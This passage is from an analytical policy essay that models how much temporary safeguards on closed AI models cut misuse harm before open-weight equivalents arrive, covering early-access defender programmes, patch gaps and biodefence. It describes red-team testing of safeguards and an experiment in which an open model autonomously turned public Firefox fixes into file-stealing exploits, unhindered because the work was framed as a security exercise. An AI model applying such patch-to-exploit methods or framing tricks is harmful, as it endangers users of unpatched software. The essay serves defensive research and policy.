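Suppose *h* is 10 (say, $10 million of losses), *d* is 0.8, *L* is 6 and *s* is 0.9. A six-month lag is within the range that AISI measured for hacking. Over 36 months, harm without safeguards totals 360. Safeguards prevent 8 a month for the first six months and 0.8 a month for the other 30, or 48 + 24 = 72. Harm therefore falls by 20%, to 288.

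A third of that reduction in harm comes after the lag has ended, from the tenth of blocked misuse that doesn't move to an open model. The percentage also depends heavily on the length of the period measured. Under the same assumptions, safeguards prevent 44% of the harm over one year and 12% over ten.

### How much misuse safeguards stop

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a method a developer could use to estimate *d*. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards and record how long it takes. The developer adds that time to what a novice would need with an unrestricted model, then considers how long novices are likely to persist. If a project takes ten weeks with an unrestricted model and safeguards add five, the safeguards stop everyone who would give up between the tenth week and the fifteenth. Clymer and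 colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

One company's safeguards can be much stronger than those of closed models as a group. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of the dangerous biology prompts in the test by Marshall and colleagues, while three other closed models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, together answered about 60%. If misusers can move freely between closed services, *d* might be closer to 0.4 than 0.8, which would halve the saving to 36. Refusal rates are only a rough guide to *d*, because they leave out bans and monitoring.

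The model also assumes that misuse causes harm immediately. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a reliable way around a closed model's safeguards suddenly appears. In their example, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, because each attempt at misuse takes time. Harm from an open-weight release would probably be delayed in a similar way, but the developer couldn't respond by restricting access. The delay hardly changes the value of the lag, since people misusing an unguarded closed model would need the same time to cause harm.

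### When defences improve too

Now suppose that defences halve the monthly harm after the first six months, whether or not closed models have safeguards. Without safeguards, harm is 60 in the first six months and 150 in the next 30, for a total of 210. With safeguards, the total is 150, so they prevent 60, or 29% of the harm.

The harm that safeguards prevent has fallen from 72 to 60 because there is less left to prevent after the lag. But it is now a larger percentage of the total harm without safeguards, because defences mostly remove harm that safeguards would have missed. Defences reduce that total by 150 but reduce the amount safeguards prevent by only 12. The first six months, when safeguards work best, therefore account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

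This comparison doesn't attribute any of the improvement in defences to safeguards. If defences improved only because defenders could use the closed model before attackers had unrestricted access to it, safeguards contributed to that improvement. Without them, there would be 36 months of full harm, so the harm prevented is 210.

| When defences halve the harm | Harm without safeguards | Harm with safeguards | Saving |
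|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 360 | 288 | 72 (20%) |
| After month 6 in both cases | 210 | 150 | 60 (29%) |
| After month 6 with safeguards, month 12 without | 240 | 150 | 90 (38%) |
| After month 6 with safeguards, never without | 360 | 150 | 210 (58%) |
| After month 12 with safeguards, month 6 without | 210 | 178 | 32 (15%) |

The 58% figure is probably too high, because attacks would push defenders to act even without a head start. The third row, where early access brings better defences forward by six months, seems more realistic.

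The last row shows what happens if safeguards slow defenders down. In the model, a six-month delay to defences cuts the harm prevented almost in half, and a delay of about 13 months eliminates it. The programmer antirez argues that safeguards are already slowing defenders down, because open-source maintainers outside the special access programmes can't find all the bugs they otherwise could.

The end of the lag also works as a deadline for defenders. Finishing three months early reduces total harm by only 3, because safeguards are already stopping most misuse during those months, while finishing three months late increases it by about 14.

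### When the length of the lag matters most

With no improvement in defences, the saving over 36 months varies as follows:

| Lag | Half switch | 75% switch | 90% switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 156 (43%) | 90 (25%) | 50 (14%) | 24 (7%) |
| 6 months | 168 (47%) | 108 (30%) | 72 (20%) | 48 (13%) |
| 12 months | 192 (53%) | 144 (40%) | 115 (32%) | 96 (27%) |

Each extra month of lag prevents *d* × *h* × *s* of harm, so the lag matters most when nearly everyone switches to open models. Extending it from three months to twelve quadruples the harm prevented if all blocked misuse moves to open models, but increases it by less than a quarter if half does.

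An extra month of lag also prevents more harm while defences are still weak. If defences halve the harm after month 6, a seventh month prevents 3.6 units instead of 7.2.

Cutting the switching share from 90% to 80% prevents another 24 units, as much as 3.3 extra months of lag would. Developers have little control over this share, but the cost of running large models keeps some people from switching. Lambert guessed in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, 2026) that a model the size of Mythos Preview would need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. The switching share probably rises over time, as smaller models gain the same abilities and people find out about them.

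### Steady harms and single catastrophes

Fraud causes harm steadily over time. If criminals get a useful tool six months later, they have six fewer months to use it, and they don't make up for the lost time afterwards. The model fits this kind of harm well.

Delaying a model's release may not reduce the risk of a single catastrophe. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing risks that grow with the time spent in a dangerous situation from risks that come from a single transition. If publishing a model creates a one-off 5% chance that someone soon uses it to start a pandemic, moving the release from January to July leaves the chance at 5%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the same point about dangerous technologies in general, that changing the date of a risky experiment doesn't change the probability that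 it goes wrong.

The danger may instead continue for as long as people have the model. If the risk is 0.1% a month, delaying publication by six months lowers the chance of a catastrophe over the first 36 months from 3.5% to 3.0%. But the risk continues after those 36 months, so the delay mainly postpones a catastrophe. Six more months of normal life are valuable, but much less valuable than avoiding the catastrophe altogether.

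Delaying a model's release prevents some catastrophes if the danger is falling for reasons unrelated to the release. Suppose public access today would carry a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, and better vaccines and screening cut that risk by a twentieth each month. The total chance of a catastrophe is about 18% if the model comes out today and about 14% if it comes out in six months. But if people start working on defences only after the release, the chance stays at about 18% despite the delay.

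Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly argue that speeding up all technology doesn't raise the long-run risk of human extinction and often lowers it, because safer technology also arrives sooner. They allow that the risk can rise if only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on their own schedule. A safeguard fits this exception if it slows misusers but not vaccine research. A filter that also blocks vaccine researchers loses part of that advantage.

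The speed of defence matters as much as the lag. If defences halve the danger every six months, a six-month delay roughly halves the eventual risk. If they take three years to halve it, the same delay lowers the risk by only about 11%. Biology may be closer to the slow case. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance* reports that Dario Amodei expects biological defences to take years to build even in the best case, while a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly.

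In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also took strong precautions. If those precautions lasted only six months, they would reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, preventing more than 400 expected deaths.

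That figure is too high for a temporary safeguard on a closed model. The precautions included mandatory screening of DNA orders, protection against jailbreaks, and a rule that frontier models must stay closed. That rule would leave blocked users with no new open-weight frontier model to switch to. Part of the benefit might also come from delaying harm rather than preventing it.

### The moving window

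Closed models keep gaining abilities, so their safeguards always have something to protect. With a six-month lag, they fully protect only the abilities gained in the past six months, because older ones are available in open-weight models without those safeguards.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policies that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models. The cost of reproducing a fixed ability keeps falling, so a policy that tries to contain it has to restrict more and more people. Biological and cyber misuse mostly concern fixed abilities.

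Suppose closed models gain one dangerous ability every month, and each would cause one unit of harm a month without safeguards. Safeguards stop 80% of misuse, but open-weight models match each ability after six months, and everyone misusing it then switches to them. After the first six months, safeguards cover only the six newest abilities and prevent 4.8 units of harm a month. That is 40% of the potential monthly harm after one year but only 13% after three years, when open-weight models have 30 of the 36 abilities.

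If defenders make each ability harmless a year after it first appears, only twelve abilities are dangerous at once. Safeguards cover the newest six and keep preventing 40% of the harm indefinitely. Without the defenders' work, safeguards still prevent the same amount of harm each month, but the harm from abilities they no longer cover keeps growing.

The window is more valuable if new abilities are more dangerous than old ones. A model that can find and exploit flaws without guidance deserves more protection than one that writes convincing phishing emails. But an ability that could help kill many people remains just as dangerous once open-weight models have it. Defenders can use this year's closed models against attacks built with last year's open ones, though Toner thinks this works only in some cases and should be one part of a broader effort.

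Maintaining the lag could also get harder. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced models, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends also reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

### Testing the "little practical security" claim

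We can use the model to test SecureBio's claim that closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. Suppose the lag is four months and safeguards stop 95% of misuse.

| Situation | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Open equivalent already exists, everyone switches | 0% |
| Open equivalent already exists, 90% switch | 9.5% |
| New ability, over three years, everyone switches | 11% |
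| New ability, over three years, 90% switch | 19% |
| New ability, during the four-month lag | 95% |

The claim is right about abilities that open models already have. If a permissive open model can already answer a question about a virus, a refusal from Claude stops only people who won't or can't use that model. This applies to much of the laboratory knowledge covered by today's virology tests.

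The claim is too strong for new abilities, because it applies only when an equally capable open model exists, and during the lag, by definition, none does. Over three years, safeguards prevent a tenth to a fifth of the harm, which is modest but worth having if the harm is serious. Marshall and colleagues make the claim more carefully, writing that a 96% refusal rate "matters far less" if people can easily get a comparable model that refuses 6% of the time.

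### The case for temporary safeguards

Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. This argument doesn't require safeguards to last. It also makes forecasting valuable, because defenders who expect an ability can start preparing before any closed model has it. Lambert, who advocates open models, called the delay "a total blessing", although he put it at 6 to 18 months, longer than most 2026 measurements.

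The lag also gives governments time to react to early harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) argues that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but respond strongly to the first small one. On this view, criminals would use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments would restrict those models long before the internet collapsed. The essay argues that the same would happen in biology, because AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

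The main weakness of this argument, which the essay acknowledges, is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly. Suppose attempts happen once every two years on average, and AI goes from doubling the danger to multiplying it a thousandfold in 18 months. There is then a 47% chance that nobody makes an attempt during those 18 months, so the first attack could already be a catastrophe. The essay argues that attacks would become more frequent as well as deadlier, and that large-scale hacking would alarm governments anyway. Both are plausible, but governments might respond to hacking by fixing software and do nothing about pathogens.

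### The case against relying on them

A safeguard may delay a patient attacker by less than the six-month lag. Someone planning a biological attack could spend those months buying equipment and practising harmless techniques, then use an open model for the help that a closed model would have refused. If that preparation takes six months anyway, the safeguard doesn't delay the attack.

Safeguards could also make people complacent. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If governments rely on it and a breakthrough makes powerful models cheap to train, the damage will be greater because nobody has prepared. They would rather put the effort into protecting schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders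 for synthetic DNA.

They accept that short-term limits can give defenders time, so they disagree with Toner mostly about emphasis. Their objection is strongest if safeguards and defences compete for the same money and political attention. A filter that an AI company pays for takes little from a hospital's security budget, but it might still make a government feel less urgency about improving defences.

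Defenders need capable models too. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) cites Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 as evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. A letter signed by 235 companies, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), adds that closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Both are good reasons to let defenders use open models, but they don't show that closed models should help anyone who asks, because a developer can apply looser safeguards to vetted defenders than to the public.

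### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safeguard that placed an unusually heavy burden on legitimate users. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. When a filter triggered, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model's entire release by weeks or months.

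In August, a new filter cut these interruptions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Students and doctors benefited most. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it was unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The remaining restrictions therefore mainly affected the researchers who could have gained most from the model, including some who work on defences.

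Counting the harm to legitimate users changes how long safeguards are worth keeping. Suppose safeguards do these users the equivalent of 2 units of harm a month. Over 36 months that adds up to 72 units, which cancels out all the harm prevented in the first example. If the developer instead drops the safeguards when an open-weight equivalent appears, they prevent 48 units of harm and do 12 to legitimate users, for a net benefit of 36.

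That conclusion depends on the switching share, which nobody has measured. If the share is 90%, safeguards prevent only 0.8 units of harm a month after the lag, less than they cause. If it is 50%, they prevent 4 units a month, and keeping them for all 36 months gives a net benefit of 96 units. The break-even point is 75%. A developer that assumes everyone switches could therefore remove safeguards that still prevent more harm than they cause.

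More precise filters make this decision easier. If the loss from unanswered questions fell by 85%, from 2 units a month to 0.3, safeguards would be worth keeping after the lag even with 90% switching. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the questions Fable 5 still doesn't answer include the most valuable ones.

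## What defenders do before open equivalents arrive

A lag of four to seven months is long enough for a well-staffed software company to fix a known flaw, but much of the open-source software that volunteers maintain takes longer to fix. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to their most capable hacking models. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most biological defences take years to build, so work on them has to start well before a closed model becomes dangerous.

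### Time to prepare

AISI's "preparation time" starts when a closed model gains an ability, while Toner's "adaptation buffer" starts once people can clearly forecast that ability. If the forecast comes four months before the closed model and the lag is six months, defenders have ten months. Modest delays to open releases lengthen the buffer. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

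Forecasts are least useful when a model jumps ahead of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, so anyone who had planned around it had much less time to prepare than they expected.

Before open equivalents arrive, defenders can do more than use AI models to counter harmful ones. Bernardi and colleagues divide the work into avoidance, which makes misuse harder or riskier; defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these could mean agreements that help police catch attackers abroad, repairs to vulnerable software, and backup power, which helps no matter which flaw the attacker used.

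People also have to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked, all before the buffer runs out. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. They recommend giving defenders access to frontier models while widely available models lag behind. They expect this to help against hacking if frontier models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. So far, fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them.

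### Early access in 2026

Anthropic began its Project Glasswing programme in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

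OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a set of models and tools for finding flaws, writing fixes and checking that they work. Organisations have to apply to use it. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI gave defenders the full release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September, promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for essential services. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights about a week earlier. Defenders could still get better models through Daybreak, but many of the organisations this money was meant for had missed the chance to use abilities like GLM-5.3's before they became openly available.

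### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. For some of the flaws it reports, an outside security firm first reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November straight to the projects' maintainers without this check. The maintainers then have to design, test and release a fix. Openwall (2026) quotes early totals from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives later ones.

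| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate probably exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic misses some fixes, many reports were recent, and some describe bugs that are harmless or not real. But Anthropic also had almost 33,000 other possible flaws that it had not yet reported. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they checked, although they gave priority to the ones that looked most serious.

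By then, the maintainers no longer had a head start over open-weight models roughly comparable to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had been public since August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two days after the November count.

Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the 75 serious flaws they had patched by then, out of 530 reported. The programme was six weeks old, so the average could not include any repair that took longer than that.

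Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. These companies had paid staff and did not need to coordinate with outside volunteers. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

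Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the shortage of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results without the details. Anthropic says it keeps unpatched flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers. It has posted a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later use the hashes to check that Anthropic did not change the record, but they can't tell from them how serious the unpublished flaws are.

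A patch also protects only the people who install it. Whoever finds a flaw customarily gives the software's maker up to 90 days before publishing it. ActiveState, which sells tools for managing open-source software, says organisations take over 60 days on average to deal with a critical flaw. If the maker uses its full 90 days and the user then takes 60, the repair takes about five months. That is too long for a four-month lag, and it fits within a seven-month lag only if someone finds the flaw in the first weeks.

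### How a fix gives the flaw away

Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see which lines of code a fix changed. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it into memory, the old version probably didn't. An attacker can then try sending overlong messages to users who have not updated. The "patch gap" is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

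Working backwards from a security fix to an exploit used to take scarce expertise, which gave users time to update. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could do this work. From 18 Firefox fixes, the model built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so these attacks show that keeping code private is only a partial defence. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model needed 31 minutes to show that it could trigger the first Windows flaw, and the slowest exploit took 5.7 hours.

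Many organisations cannot update that quickly. Axios notes that they often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require them to shut a service down. Attackers can already move faster than that. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in under ten hours. The attackers in these cases may not have used AI.

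Early-access programmes produce thousands of repairs, and each repair has the side effect of making the flaw easier to exploit on machines that have not been updated. The repairs protect owners who update promptly, but may leave those who never update less safe than if nobody had found the flaws.

Keeping the flaw secret for longer is also risky, because someone else may find it. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day custom wrongly assumes the first finder is probably the only one. A case in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* supports him. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently. OpenAI, Cloudflare and others spent two months helping PHP's maintainers prepare fixes and temporary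 protections before the flaw became public. Two months is well within the lag, but few of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list can expect that much help.

Some protections do not depend on a patch. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. An organisation can put these in place without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

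### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap. Firefox suited the test because Mozilla develops it in public, so fixes appear in the code before users receive them. Cornelißen's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) adds that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix. These precautions work best when attackers cannot easily pick out the security fixes among other changes.

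In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords.

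GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In one attempt, the model used a fix that had not yet shipped to work out how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections blocked its access to the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked.

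Attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw in addition to the published fixes. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the next attacker would need to find another.

The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. A novice could not expect the same result for $1,000, though a criminal group could spread the set-up cost over many attacks. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome after the researchers spent roughly another $100,000. They do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, which the researchers had presented as a security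 exercise.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. They also want faster releases. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but if a fix becomes public just after one release and ships in the next, an attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit still has five days to use it, and longer against people who put off updating.

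### Biological defences

Biological defences depend on factories, medical trials, equipment and law, which a closed model can speed up much less than the search for software flaws. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in biosecurity.

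Screening means that a company making DNA to order checks each order against known dangerous sequences and verifies who the customer is. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, but it was 2023 before an executive order tried to make federally funded researchers buy from companies that screen. In 2025 a new administration ordered a revision of the resulting rules. A single company can start screening in months, but this achieves little if buyers can go to a company that doesn't screen.

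Covid-19 shows how quickly defenders can develop a vaccine under exceptional pressure. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later. That speed depended on years of earlier research, enormous public funding and knowing the pathogen. During the lag, defenders don't know which pathogen an attacker might choose, so they can prepare factories and trial plans but cannot finish the vaccine.

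Detection has a similar problem. The United States set up its national system for finding the Covid virus in wastewater in September 2020, eight months after the genome was published. Most wastewater monitoring looks for pathogens officials chose in advance, so it could miss an unfamiliar one.

| Defence | Feasible within about six months | Likely to take years |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Individual companies adopt existing screening software | Governments require screening in every major market |
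| Vaccines | Health agencies agree plans for emergency trials | Researchers develop a universal flu vaccine |
| Protective equipment | Governments buy and store masks | Manufacturers build large reserve capacity |
| Detection | Laboratories add sites to an existing network | Routine monitoring recognises unfamiliar pathogens |

Open-weight models took at most a year to match OpenAI's o3 on virology questions. If a defence takes three years to build and the lag is one year, work has to begin two years before any closed model has the dangerous ability. That makes forecasting more important in biology than in hacking. If the buffer began in 2025, as Toner believes, a three-year project started that year would finish in 2028. Governments can justify starting without being sure of the forecast, because most of these defences also help against natural outbreaks.

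### Defenders outside the programmes

Early access goes first to organisations that a developer can easily identify and trust. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI's money will go first to operators of essential services in the United States and later to other countries. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September, but Ukraine is a prominent target with close American ties. A small hospital in a poor country is unlikely to get access early.

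Organisations outside the programmes still benefit when others fix software they use. Anthropic's dashboard lists a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries use for health data. A ministry can install a fix without access to Claude. But if it has too few technical staff to update promptly, the published fix may help an attacker before it helps the ministry. Biological defences can also reach poorer countries late. A year after Britain authorised the first Covid vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

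Many volunteer maintainers already receive more reports of flaws than they can handle, and a model that is better at finding flaws would bring in more. Maintainers need people to sort the reports and to write and test fixes. Anthropic says it is supporting Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help them with this work.

Open-weight models have clear advantages for defenders who are waiting for approval or will never get it. Nobody has to apply to use them, and an organisation can run them on its own computers to examine confidential code, as Hugging Face did with its attack log. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to frontier level. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, accept that the model's abilities can help defenders.

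An open-weight release narrows the gap between small defenders and large ones, but it gives small defenders no head start on attackers, who can download the model on the same day. Attackers can act once they find one working flaw, whereas defenders have to find that flaw, repair it and get the repair installed.

Earlier access to closed models could help small organisations prepare for open equivalents. Anthropic says many of its generally available models already find large numbers of software flaws, and it lets verified security professionals use them with some safeguards removed. If a developer gave small organisations access to its strongest model two months before an open equivalent appeared, they could use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. But the developer would have to vet thousands of applicants it knows little about, and one mistake could give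 an attacker the same early access.
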